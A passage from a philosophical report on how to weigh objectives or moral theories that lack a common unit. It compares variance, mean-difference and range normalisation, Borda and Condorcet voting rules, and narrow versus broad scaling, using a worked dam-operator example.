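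The choice of $p$ determines how much larger an objective's gap can be when it has fewer options at stake. Suppose one objective rates two options good and two bad, with a gap of 2 between the pairs. A second objective rates one option good, one bad, and the other two exactly halfway between. If both objectives are to have equal influence, the sum of absolute differences allows the second a gap of 4, so halving the number of options at stake doubles the allowed gap. Euclidean distance allows about 2.8, and the largest difference allows only 2, which gives no compensation for having fewer options at stake. The Euclidean answer is a compromise between two simpler ones, and it isn't clear why it should be fairer than either. If anything, the analogy of spending credit favours the sum, because an objective charged for each option in proportion to the distance it moves that option faces a total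 charge proportional to the sum of those distances.

Euclidean distance differs mathematically from the other two measures in being isotropic, meaning that rotating the space changes no distances. But a rotation mixes the options together, so it can turn an objective that splits the list into two pairs into one that distinguishes only two options. Isotropy won't persuade someone who sees no reason to treat those two objectives as equivalent. All three measures already satisfy the more compelling symmetry, that relabelling the options should make no difference.

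In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) come closer to proving that the Euclidean picture is special. Each point in their space is a set of preferences, so the utility columns $u$ and $10u+3$ are the same point. They want a distance measure that treats all options alike and preserves agreement. This second condition means that if Alice gradually adopts Betty's preferences by the shortest route, the two keep agreeing on every comparison between lotteries that they agreed on at the start. With four or more options, the only smooth (Riemannian) measure that meets both conditions, apart from a choice of unit, is the angle between the two columns after subtracting their means. With three options, a measure built from range-normalised columns also meets them.

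This theorem can't settle the question, though. It supports a Euclidean measure of how much two objectives disagree, but variance normalisation requires a measure of how far one objective is from indifference. The space has no such distances. A column and ten times that column are the same point, and complete indifference is left out because no distance can accommodate it. Durand and colleagues warn against using their representation to compare one person's utilities with another's.

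### Say as voting power

A voter's *voting power* is the probability that her vote decides the election if every combination of the other votes is equally likely. The second argument applies this idea to objectives. Because an objective can have any weight, rather than a single vote, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the effect of the first tiny amount of weight.

Let $S$ be the compound utility of everything the agent already pursues, and suppose nobody knows what $S$ looks like. The agent now gives a small weight $p$ to a further objective $T$, so the new compound utility is $(1-p)S+pT$. Take two options, X and Y, where $T$ favours X. The change reverses the agent's ranking of the two only if $S$ favoured Y, and by a small enough margin:

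$$0 < S(Y)-S(X) < \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl(T(X)-T(Y)\bigr).$$

If $p$ is 0.01 and $T$ favours X by 2, Y's lead must be smaller than about 0.02 for $T$ to reverse the choice. If $T$ favours X by 4, the lead can be up to about 0.04. As long as the probabilities are smooth, a lead of 0.03 is about as likely as one of 0.01, so doubling the strength of $T$'s preference doubles the chance of a reversal. In general, the chance is proportional to $p$ times the difference $T(X)-T(Y)$.

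The tiny weight matters only if it changes which option ranks first. The chance that three or more options are so nearly tied that the weight could put any of them first is of order $p^2$, which becomes negligible next to $p$. The overall chance of changing the decision is therefore proportional to the sum of $|T(X)-T(Y)|$ over all pairs of options, which is the sum that MD normalisation equalises.

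However, changing a decision is worth more to an objective when the difference is large. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a utilitarian has much less reason to care about winning a decision over a pinprick than one over a million lives. They therefore multiply the chance of each reversal by what $T$ gains from it. The gain is $T(X)-T(Y)$ and the chance is proportional to the same difference, so the expected gain is proportional to its square. The sum of squared differences over all pairs equals $n^2$ times the variance, so equalising the expected gain means equalising the variance.

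In the dam example, the absolute differences over the six pairs add up to 310 for energy and 305 for fish, so in the original units a little extra weight is almost equally likely to change the decision for either. The squared differences add up to 20,200 for energy and 27,275 for fish, so fish gains more from each bit of weight. This is because the decisions that extra weight changes for fish tend to be between C and a far worse option. Variance normalisation offsets that advantage by shrinking the fish column.

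The gains still need a unit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require gains to be measured on the same scale that the agent uses to decide. Multiplying an objective by $k$ then multiplies both the chance and the gain by $k$, so their product, the expected gain, is multiplied by $k^2$. Dividing each objective by its standard deviation therefore gives every objective the same expected gain.

They describe this condition as weak-sounding but sufficient for the proof. The result depends heavily on it. If we measured each gain as a share of the objective's range instead, equal expected gains would require energy's multiplier to be 1.35 times that of fish, whereas variance normalisation makes it 1.16 times. And if there is no fact about how a gain for fish compares with a gain for energy, equal gains on the scheme's own scale show only that the scheme is consistent with itself. MD avoids this problem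 because it equalises probabilities, which have no unit. Variance normalisation better explains why influence is worth having, but MD assumes less about comparing objectives that are supposed to be incomparable.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The formal result covers many decisions at once. There is a countable set of possible options, and each decision offers a finite selection of them. One probability distribution, $P$, gives the chance of facing each decision. Another, $Q$, describes the agent's ignorance about the normalised objectives that make up $S$. The theorem needs five assumptions:

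- Smoothness: $Q$ has no lumps, so no exact value of $S$ has a positive probability.
- Boundedness: averaged over decisions, the chance of changing the outcome per unit of added weight stays finite.
- First ignorance assumption: $Q$ treats all options alike, so swapping their labels changes no probabilities.
- Second ignorance assumption: $Q$ rules out practically no pattern of values in advance.
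- Third ignorance assumption: under $P$, whether one option is available is independent of which others are.

Given these, a scheme gives every objective the same chance of changing the decision if and only if it equalises

$$\sum_{X,Y} P(X)\,P(Y)\,|T(X)-T(Y)|,$$

where $P(X)$ is the probability that X is among the available options. It gives every objective the same expected gain, measured on its own scale, if and only if it equalises the corresponding sum with $(T(X)-T(Y))^2$. These are MD and variance in their broad versions, which set the scale over all the decisions the agent might face.

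The first ignorance assumption matters most. The chance of a reversal depends on how likely $S$ is to be almost tied between two options, and only symmetry makes that likelihood the same for every pair. Without symmetry, some differences would count for more than others and neither sum would follow.

The symmetry fails once the agent knows something about its other objectives. Suppose everything else the dam operator cares about puts option C far below the rest. A little weight on fish can't make C the best option, so C's high value on fish doesn't affect the choice, but it still inflates the standard deviation of the fish column. Among the three viable options, the largest difference on the fish column is 10, or 0.24 after normalisation, while the largest on the energy column is 55, or 1.55. Fish therefore has very little influence on the choice, partly because of variance normalisation.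 Equal say holds on average for an agent that knows nothing yet about its objectives, so it need not hold for an agent with two known objectives.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper about compromises between agents with different values, also calls the ignorance assumptions relatively strong. It describes variance normalisation as making everyone equally likely to change the best option, but according to the theorem, MD does that. Its main complaint is that variance normalisation can leave one party expecting to lose from the compromise, which is a serious fault when parties are free to refuse. A single agent's objectives are not parties that can refuse, so the complaint applies to the dam only if energy and fish have representatives who could. One attraction of the scheme for such representatives is that, under the theorem's ignorance assumptions, they can't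 expect to gain by misreporting their values.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance is the best statistic to equalise, because it is the only one that both arguments can support. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first argument leads to variance only if we choose Euclidean distance, and the second only if we count gains on the scheme's own scale. The alternative choices lead to range or MADAM in the first argument and MD in the second. The voting-power argument seems the better of the two, since it at least gives a reason for squaring.

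### How much each option counts

Every average over options depends on how we count them. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two theories that value four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of values have a variance of 54. If the agent notices two slightly different ways of carrying out the fourth option and lists them separately, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. The second theory then loses influence relative to the first, although nothing of moral importance has changed. Range normalisation doesn't have this problem, because repeating a value never changes the highest or lowest value.

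They reply by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1, and weighting the variance by size. If the fourth option has a size of 1/4, its two versions share that quarter and both variances stay at 54. The sizes form an *option measure*, which all the schemes in this report need in some form.

This solves the problem of splitting, but someone has to supply the measure, and which option wins can depend on it. Suppose option A has a measure of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each. The standard deviations become 37.5 for energy and 38.7 for fish. That gap is too small for A to win, so the operator switches to C. A is the best option for energy, and it loses because its measure was increased.

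Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the agent's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities it would assign before any evidence, which stays fixed. Its current probabilities would change as it learned and made decisions, and so would the exchange rate between theories. But unless rationality requires a particular prior, the fundamental prior is a brute psychological fact about the agent, which is an odd basis for deciding how much a river's fish count against its electricity. An agent that acts over many time steps must also choose what to take the variance over, and *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* points out that earlier work on variance voting doesn't specify this.

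### Infinite variance

With a measure in place, variance normalisation can handle some objectives that have no best or worst option. If the $k$-th option is worth $k$ and has probability $1/2^k$, the values have no upper limit, but the mean and variance are both 2. MacAskill and colleagues count this as an advantage over range normalisation, but claim it only for many unbounded theories. The probability of extreme values has to fall quickly enough for the variance to be finite.

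If the probabilities shrink too slowly as the values grow, the variance is infinite. Suppose the $k$-th option is worth $1.5^k$ and has probability $1/2^k$. The mean is 3, but the variance is infinite because the squared values grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If the agent cuts the list off, the standard deviation is finite but keeps growing as the cutoff moves out, so the objective's multiplier falls towards zero. An objective with enormous possible stakes would then have almost no influence on any ordinary decision.

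MD and MADAM do better here because both remain finite whenever the mean does, which is another reason to consider them when nobody knows how extreme the options might get. None of the three methods works for an objective whose average distance from any fixed value is infinite.

### Stakes

The remaining objection is that fairness is owed to people, not theories. MacAskill and colleagues answer it by giving equal say only to incomparable theories. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, raises a related objection. Suppose an agent's credence is split evenly between Peter Singer's demanding view of what affluent people owe to the poor and Dudeism, a religion modelled on a film character, which advises everyone to take it easy. Intuitively, she should put far more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling and drinking White Russians. But once she normalises,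 Dudeism has as much say as Singer's view. Baker concludes that normalisation stops extreme theories from dominating only by making the agent entirely insensitive to stakes.

The broad version lets one theory have more at stake than another in a single decision, so "altogether" is too strong. But it doesn't let a theory have more at stake overall, and that is enough for the example to work. The best reply is that the intuition relies on a comparison. If we can see that more is at stake on Singer's view, the two outlooks are comparable and we shouldn't normalise them. This reply defends using variance for objectives that really have no common unit, but not as a general cure for extreme theories.

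Even the narrower use has an awkward consequence, which MacAskill and colleagues illustrate in arguing against normalisation as an account of how theories really compare. A man called Meursault gradually becomes a nihilist. He stops believing first that art has value, then that other people's interests give him reasons, and finally that his own happiness matters. Less and less seems to be at stake for him. But a scheme that equalises the spread scales up whatever he still values at each step, so the spread stays constant until he values nothing, when it drops straight to zero. An objective that is barely distinguishable from indifference therefore receives full weight.

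The dam operator can deal with this more easily than someone who is unsure about morality. A credence has to follow the evidence for a theory, so the agent can't lower it because most decisions matter little according to that theory. The operator's weights can also reflect importance, so a trivial objective can have a small weight. But to set the weights that way, the operator has to judge how much the whole spread of energy values matters compared with the whole spread of fish values, which is already a comparison between the two objectives.

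## The Borda rule and other methods that use only rankings

Range and variance normalisation both require the distances between an objective's options, but some objectives only rank their options. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably one of them. It ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone in need, but they doubt it makes sense to ask, even roughly, which gap is larger. The sizes of such gaps are normally derived from how a theory ranks lotteries, which works only if that ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Theories that stay close to common sense often don't meet them.

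Suppose the dam operator's information about fish comes from a biologist who can rank the options (C, B, D, A from best to worst) but can't compare lotteries. Values of 100, 10, 5 and 0 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 90, 80 and 0. Range normalisation picks C with the first set of values and B with the second, so its result depends on numbers the biologist didn't provide.

Some philosophers concluded that an agent in this position could only follow its most credible theory. Jacob Ross thought that if theories were generally incomparable, this would mean "the near impotence of practical reason". In 2016 William MacAskill proposed treating the problem as an election. Each theory is a voter, its ranking is its ballot, and the agent's credence in the theory determines how many votes it has.

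### The weighted Borda rule

An option's Borda score on an objective is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by the objective's weight, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. If there are no ties, counting only the options ranked below gives the same order. The dam's scores, counted this way, are as follows.

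| Option | Ranked below it by E | Ranked below it by F | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.44 |
| B | 2 | 2 | **2.00** |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1.56 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The operator picks B, which no weighted sum of the original values can select.

The subtraction matters when an objective ties some options. Suppose it ranks A and B equally, above C and D, which also tie. Counting only the options below each one gives scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0, which total 4, whereas under a strict ranking the total would be 6. With the subtraction, the scores add up to zero for every objective.

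Comparing every pair of options head to head and adding up each option's margins gives the same totals. C beats each of the others by 0.52 to 0.48, so its three margins of 0.04 add up to 0.12. B beats A by 0.04, loses to C by 0.04, and beats D by 1 because both objectives prefer B to D, so its total is 1. B therefore wins only because D is included, even though the operator would never choose D. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to including such inferior options and clones.

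### Evenly spaced ranks

The Borda rule is itself a normalisation scheme, but it replaces an objective's values with evenly spaced scores instead of just stretching or shrinking them. With $n$ options, every strict ranking gets scores from 0 to $n-1$, with a range of $n-1$ and a variance of $(n^2-1)/12$. In the dam example, these are 3 and 1.25 for both objectives. Equalising the range or the variance would therefore change nothing, so the choice between those schemes no longer matters.

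It matters instead whether the options really are evenly spaced. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring, 2023) describes the Borda school as using an option's rank to impute a strength of preference. For fish, B's value is only a tenth of the way from worst to best, but its Borda score puts it two thirds of the way up. For energy, the Borda score raises B from 55% to 67%, and these increases are enough to make B win. If B were worth 95 to fish instead of 10, it would be an excellent compromise, but the ranking would be the same, so the Borda rule can't distinguish the two cases.

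The Borda rule can also undervalue a compromise. MacAskill and colleagues consider two equally credible theories. The first assigns options A, B and C values of 10, 9 and 0, and the second assigns them 0, 90 and 100. On both theories, B is nine tenths of the way from the worst option to the best, but all three options get the same Borda score. Variance normalisation picks B. This is why they use the Borda rule only for theories that give just a ranking, and use variance normalisation for theories that give values but no common unit.

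### Favourites and head-to-head contests

Two simpler rules also need only rankings. *My Favourite Theory* follows the theory with the highest credence. *My Favourite Option* picks the option most likely to be best, found by adding up the credences of the theories that rank each option first. Both pick C at the dam, but they can give different answers. Suppose the operator lists salmon and trout as separate objectives, each with a weight of 0.26 and the original fish ranking. My Favourite Theory then follows energy and picks A, while My Favourite Option still picks C because the two weights add up to 0.52.

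MacAskill and colleagues reject both rules because of a case about a judge, Julia. She is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent, but if she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. She can convict (A), call for a retrial (B) or acquit (C). She has 35% credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks the options A > B > C, 34% in common-sense morality, which ranks them B > C > A, and 31% in a deontological theory that ranks them C > B > A.

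Both rules select conviction, although theories with 65% of her credence rank it last. Every theory ranks a retrial first or second, and it is only one percentage point less likely than conviction to be best. The Borda scores are 1.34 for a retrial, 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction, so the Borda rule selects a retrial. This seems right, though it is easier to accept if we assume that a retrial is fairly good on the theories that rank it second, which the rankings don't show.

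Condorcet methods also choose the retrial. These methods pick the option that beats every other head-to-head, if there is one, and a retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. In another of MacAskill's cases, a manager must choose between three job applicants. He has 30% credence in the ranking A > B > C, 30% in B > C > A, and 40% in C > A > B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no applicant beats both of the others. The Simpson–Kramer method, a Condorcet method, then picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. C's worst defeat is by 20 percentage points and the others' are by 40, so C wins, as it also does under the Borda rule.

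Condorcet methods have a different problem at the dam. Fish has the larger weight, so its ranking decides every pairwise contest in which the objectives disagree, and the option ranked first for fish always wins overall. The same is true of any agent with two unequally weighted objectives, so an objective with 49% of the weight has no more influence than one with 1%. Of the ranking-only methods discussed here, only the Borda rule lets energy affect the choice.

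### What happens when credences change

MacAskill's main argument against Condorcet methods rests on a condition called *Updating Consistency*, which he gives in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* as his key reason for preferring the Borda rule. Under this condition, if a theory and the agent's overall ranking both place X above Y, then X should stay above Y overall when the agent's credence in that theory rises and its other credences shrink in proportion.

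In his example, a military commander named Jane has four ways to get aid through enemy territory and credence in five theories. She then hears new arguments for the fifth theory.

| Theory's ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Before the change, the Simpson–Kramer method picks D, whose worst defeat is by 4/16. Afterwards, D loses to C by 8/20, and the method picks B, whose worst defeat is by 2/20. But the fifth theory ranks D above B, so evidence for that theory has led the method to pick an option the theory ranks lower. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method can fail in this way.

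The Borda rule moves from A, which the fifth theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. (MacAskill and colleagues give the new order as D, B, C, A because they weight the fifth theory by 4 instead of 5. It should be D, C, B, A.) With a fixed list of options, the rule can't violate Updating Consistency. If X leads Y by $\Delta$ overall and by $\delta$ on the theory that gains credence, its new lead is

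$$(1-t)\Delta+t\delta$$

for some $t$ between 0 and 1, which is positive whenever both leads are.

This rules out Condorcet methods, but it doesn't single out the Borda rule. My Favourite Option passes too because, like the Borda rule, it adds up fixed scores (1 for a theory's top option and 0 for the rest). My Favourite Theory passes because the most credible theory after the change is either the old favourite or the one that gained credence, and both rank X above Y. MacAskill and colleagues therefore also require an option's score to fall with every step down a ranking, which excludes My Favourite Option. They also assume *Cancellation*, under which all options tie if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option is equally likely to be better. Peyton Young showed that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies Cancellation.

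Cancellation is harder to accept. If an agent is split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, cancellation requires a three-way tie, though B looks like a sensible compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that favouring B would be a kind of risk aversion, and that an agent should be risk-neutral here if it is risk-neutral when it has numerical values. But a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C only if B lies halfway between them on average. Rankings alone can't establish that, so assuming it means assuming the even spacing that the argument is supposed to justify.

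The argument from learning also doesn't apply to the dam example, which has only two objectives. With two objectives, a Condorcet method picks the option that the more heavily weighted one ranks highest, so giving an objective more weight never hurts that objective.

Another argument for Condorcet methods is that they give voters fewer opportunities to gain by lying about their preferences. MacAskill and colleagues give this argument no weight because a theory can't lie about its ranking. But it matters a great deal if people represent the objectives, because under the Borda rule a representative can sometimes make their preferred option win by ranking a strong rival last.

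### Giving each option a size

Like variance normalisation, the Borda rule is sensitive to how the agent lists the options. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a runaway train that will kill five people. An onlooker can do nothing (A), flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person (B), or push a large man in front of it (C). She has 40% credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks the options B, C, A, 30% in a Kantian theory that puts A first and ties B with C, and 30% in a third theory that ranks them A, B, C. Flicking the switch wins with a score of 0.5, against 0.4 for doing nothing. If the switch can go left or right and she lists these as separate options, doing nothing wins with 0.6.

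Their amendment again uses an option measure, scoring each option by the total measure of the options below it minus the total measure of those above it. If each of the three original options has a measure of 1/3, and flicking left and flicking right share the switch's third, flicking the switch wins whether it is described as one option or two. The amendment also allows infinitely many options, because their measures can still add up to 1.

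At the dam, the outcome then depends on D's share of the measure. If A, B and C have equal shares, B wins if D's share is more than a twelfth the size of A's, and otherwise C wins. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, doubts that anyone can define a measure in a principled and general way without wildly implausible results.

### Combining rankings with values

Some of an agent's objectives may assign values to options, while others only rank them. MacAskill and colleagues first consider combining the two kinds in steps. The agent adds up the theories that share a unit, combines the result with the other theories that have values by equalising their variances, and then uses the Borda rule to bring in the theories that only rank.

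They reject this because it violates Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory with 4/9 of the credence only ranks the options, in the order A, B, C. Two other theories share a unit. One has 2/9 of the credence and values A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, while the other has 3/9 and values them at 0, 10 and 20. Together these two favour C, and C wins because they hold 5/9 of the credence. If the agent then drops the theory with 2/9, the ranking theory has 4/7 of the remaining credence and A wins. So A wins after the agent drops a theory that favoured A, because the stepwise procedure had counted that theory's credence towards C.

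They tentatively prefer to do everything in one step. The agent turns each ranking into Borda scores, rescales the scores to have the same variance as the other theories' values, and adds everything up. Theories that share a unit keep it, and the agent rescales them as a group. In the example, A now wins both before and after the change.

If the operator has values for energy but only a ranking for fish, this method picks B, which scores 1.67, against 1.40 for C, 1.35 for A and 1.07 for D, with each objective's worst option counted as zero. If the operator has values for both, variance normalisation picks A, the worst option for fish. Someone representing fish would therefore do better to withhold the values and give the operator only a ranking.

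Equalising variances also changes how much weight a ranking with ties gets. Suppose there are four options, and each one's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The scores have a variance of 5 if the ranking is strict, but 4 if it ties the top two options and the bottom two. The one-step method therefore scales up the tied ranking's scores by about 12% to make the variances equal.

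Tarsney shows how large this adjustment can become. In the example, ten theories rank a million options and agree on which hundred are best. Nine of them rank all the bad options strictly, while the tenth ties them. Each step in the tenth theory's ranking therefore counts about 58 times as much as a step in the others, which turns a credence of 1% into about 37% of the effective weight. The tenth theory has this influence only because it ties options that all ten rank below the best hundred. Tarsney concludes that the agent will choose the tenth theory's top option even at 1% credence, which is too strong, since the other nine could still outweigh it if they agreed. Tarsney accepts that the objection is much weaker if the agent fixes its scale over every option it might ever face.

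The one-step method doesn't always satisfy Updating Consistency either. In another of Tarsney's examples, two theories share a unit and both prefer the first of three options to the second by 1. One of them, with 30% of the credence, also values the third option at minus a billion. That inflates the group's variance so much that its preference for the first option barely counts, and the second option wins because a third theory, also with 30%, prefers it. If the agent drops the theory with the extreme value, the first option wins, even though the dropped theory also preferred it to the second. The Borda rule still satisfies Updating Consistency when every theory supplies only a ranking, but MacAskill and colleagues can't use the condition to reject stepwise methods if their own method violates it.

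### Are there objectives that only rank?

Tarsney's more basic objection is that an ordinal theory is compatible with infinitely many sets of numbers, so choosing one means "making things up". Even a good way of turning rankings into numbers would not be enough, because some theories only divide options into permissible and impermissible, while others have several dimensions of value or allow infinite values.

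Using only each theory's ranking avoids inventing information, but it discards too much. Tarsney imagines an agent, Alice, who has 49% credence in a theory that values only pleasure and 49% in one that also values beauty. These two theories share a unit of value. Option 2 is better by 1 unit according to the first, and option 1 is better by 100 according to the second. Her remaining 2% is in a theory that ranks option 2 higher but doesn't specify by how much. If Alice uses only the rankings, option 2 wins by 51 to 49, although nearly all her credence is in theories that together strongly favour option 1. Over a series of choices, such a rule can even lead to a result that is worse according to every theory.

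Tarsney considers a two-stage method the least bad. The agent first combines theories that call for the same aggregation rule. It then combines the results using only the structure that all the theories share, which may be a ranking or just a division into permissible and impermissible options. This handles Alice's case well. But if the energy objective supplies values and the fish objective supplies a ranking, the operator has nothing to combine at the first stage, and the objective with more weight wins outright at the second. The method adds no information beyond what the objectives supply, but it gives energy no influence.

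In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr questions whether anyone should take a purely ordinal theory seriously. Such a theory can rank giving $5,000 to an effective charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school, but it can't imply that the bombing is much worse than giving a dollar less, which Carr finds absurd. She suspects that most supposedly ordinal theories have some information about the size of differences between options, just not enough to fix exact numbers, and proposes representing each theory by a set of utility functions. If a theory really has no such information, the set is so broad that the agent can generally rule out only dominated options. In the dam example, that would leave A, B and C.

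However, a little more information than a ranking can be enough. If the operator uses range normalisation and has full values for energy, C wins whenever B's value for fish is less than about 49% of the way from A's to C's. The biologist only has to judge whether B is clearly in the lower half of that range, without putting a number on it.

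## Which options the scale is computed over, and when

Suppose repairs rule out options C and D for a month, so the dam operator has to choose between A and B. B yields 45 fewer units of energy and 10 more units of fish than A. If the operator applies range normalisation to these two options alone, A gets 1 for energy and 0 for fish, B gets 0 and 1, and B wins by 0.52 to 0.48. If the operator keeps the scale computed from all four options, the lost energy counts for 0.216 and the extra fish for only 0.052, so A wins.

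*Narrow* normalisation rescales every objective anew for each decision, while *broad* normalisation sets the scale once, over all the decisions the agent might face. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* takes the two terms from Amartya Sen. Range, variance and Borda methods each have a narrow and a broad version. Lockhart's principle is narrow, and so are training methods that rescale each reward over the latest batch of experience.

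### Going round in circles

When a decision has only two options, all narrow schemes give the same answer. Each objective that isn't indifferent prefers one of the two, and the scheme makes the gap between them equally large for every such objective. The original sizes of the gaps therefore don't affect the choice, and the agent in effect takes a weighted majority vote.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this to prove that every narrow scheme can make an agent's choices cyclic. Their proof needs three options and three theories.

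| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, R and T rank B above A, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If only B and C are available, R and S rank C above B, so C wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If only A and C are available, S and T rank A above C, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The agent therefore chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, although its credences never change. If it started with A and paid a little for each swap, it could pay three times and end up with A again.

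A broad scheme can't do this, because a fixed set of multipliers gives each option a single compound utility. Suppose A, B and C are the only options this agent could ever face, and all three count equally. The theories then get equal multipliers, since each one's values are 0, 1 and 2. The options score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so C beats A and B.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the cycle a reason to reject narrow schemes, though not necessarily a decisive one. Peitler and Schlag are more sympathetic to choices that depend on the menu. They borrow an example from Sen, in which someone at dinner leaves the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were a second one. They point out that Arrow's theorem tacitly assumes *menu independence*, meaning that removing options never changes the ranking of those that remain. Their axioms for narrow range normalisation weaken this assumption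 but keep Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, so preferences about unavailable options have no effect. Their axioms for the broad version keep menu independence and weaken the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The apple example doesn't help much to defend cycles. A second apple changes the act of taking the first, which is no longer greedy, but the three theories value A, B and C the same way in every pair. Someone defending a narrow scheme has to say that a fair balance between objectives depends on which options are available. Peitler and Schlag suggest that it might, which is reasonable for a single choice but harder to accept for an agent that makes one choice after another.

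### What a broad scale needs

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put more weight on another objection to narrow schemes. Whether to tell a lie may matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on Kantianism, but a narrow scheme removes this difference because it rescales every theory's values to the same spread in every decision.

Peitler and Schlag's monopoly example shows how much the choice of options can matter. The rule favours a single price only if students make up less than about 29% of the customers, when the range is computed over every price the monopolist could charge. If the range were computed over only the two policies under discussion, each student would lose 1 and each adult would gain 1 from a single price, so the rule would always favour the larger group.

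A broad scale requires much more information, however. Sepielli considered a version that takes the range over every conceivable option. But on many moral views, how good an option is depends on what else the agent could have done, so a conceivable option may have no single value. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to average the range (or variance) over the decisions the agent might face, weighted by probability. If the dam operator expects the full list of options in half of all months and only A and B in the other half, energy's expected range is 72.5 and fish's is 55. Fish's multiplier is then about 1.3 times energy's. A still beats B, and would unless the full list were available in only about 1% of months.

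An agent often has little idea where an option falls among everything it might ever choose from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that narrow schemes are easier to use, but reply that they are offering a criterion of what is right, not a procedure for deciding. That is a fair philosophical reply, but it leaves the dam operator, who needs a number this month, without a way to calculate one.

The probabilities come from the agent's fundamental prior. If the agent used its current probabilities, it might have to choose an option knowing that it would then regret the choice, because choosing would change the scale. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds it implausible that what someone ought to do now should depend on probabilities they had in the past. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that the prior is an ad hoc addition. Both objections have some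 force, but a changing scale also has problems, which are easiest to see when the agent doesn't yet know what its objectives can achieve.

### Setting the scale before or after the facts come in

Suppose an agent has two equally weighted objectives, P and Q, and one resource that must go entirely to one of them. The agent is equally likely to be in a small world or a large one. With the resource, P gains 1 in the small world and 100 in the large one, while Q gains 1 in either. An objective that doesn't get the resource gains nothing.

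If the agent sets the scale beforehand, it uses expected gains. P's range runs from 0, if it never gets the resource, to $0.5\times1+0.5\times100=50.5$, if it always does. Q's range is 1. In the small world, giving the resource to P is worth $1/50.5$, or about 0.02, and giving it to Q is worth 1, so Q gets it. In the large world, giving it to P is worth $100/50.5$, or about 1.98, so P gets it.

If the agent computes the ranges only after it learns which world it is in, they are 1 and 1 in the small world and 100 and 1 in the large world. Dividing each objective by its range makes the two objectives tie in both worlds, and the agent settles each tie by flipping a coin.

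| Method | Small world | Large world | P's expected gain | Q's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale set beforehand | Q | P | 50 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled afterwards | Coin | Coin | 25.25 | 0.5 |

Setting the scale early almost doubles P's expected gain without reducing Q's. This is because any agent that keeps the same multipliers in every world maximises a fixed weighted sum of expected gains, so its plan is Pareto-optimal.

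Roger Myerson proved a result in the opposite direction in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981). If a rule for choosing between allocations of utility always picks a Pareto-optimal one and meets a linearity condition, it must maximise a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. Linearity means that people can expect the same utilities whether the rule is applied before or after an uncertainty resolves. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) supplies the converse for two people, showing that the rules that meet linearity and a weak form of the Pareto condition are exactly those that maximise such a sum and break ties in an egalitarian way. Range normalisation doesn't keep its weights fixed when it is recomputed in each world, and the table shows that it fails the timing condition.

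Summing range-normalised gains can still be efficient if the agent treats all possible worlds as one problem. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (2018) derives this rule from a weakened linearity condition. It presents the rule's efficiency over a lottery of future bargaining problems as an advantage over the better-known Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules.

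But efficiency doesn't guarantee that both objectives are better off. Suppose the large world has a probability of only 0.5%. The early scale still gives the small world to Q, so P's expected gain is 0.5, compared with about 0.75 from waiting and tossing a coin. Q's expected gain is 0.995, compared with 0.5 from waiting.

The coin also makes late scaling look more balanced than it usually is. If the weights were 0.48 and 0.52 instead of equal, an agent that rescaled afterwards would follow the objective with the larger weight in both worlds, no matter how much the other objective could gain in the large world. With early scaling, the agent would still follow Q in the small world and P in the large one, whichever had the larger weight.

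### Tom, Eve and the size of the universe

In 2014 Wei Dai described a bargain with the same structure. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist who discounts it heavily. They think it equally likely that the universe can support about $10^{120}$ computational operations or an unimaginably larger number. Tom promises Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve promises Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Tom gladly accepts the smaller payment because he thinks extra resources could do so much more good in a large universe.

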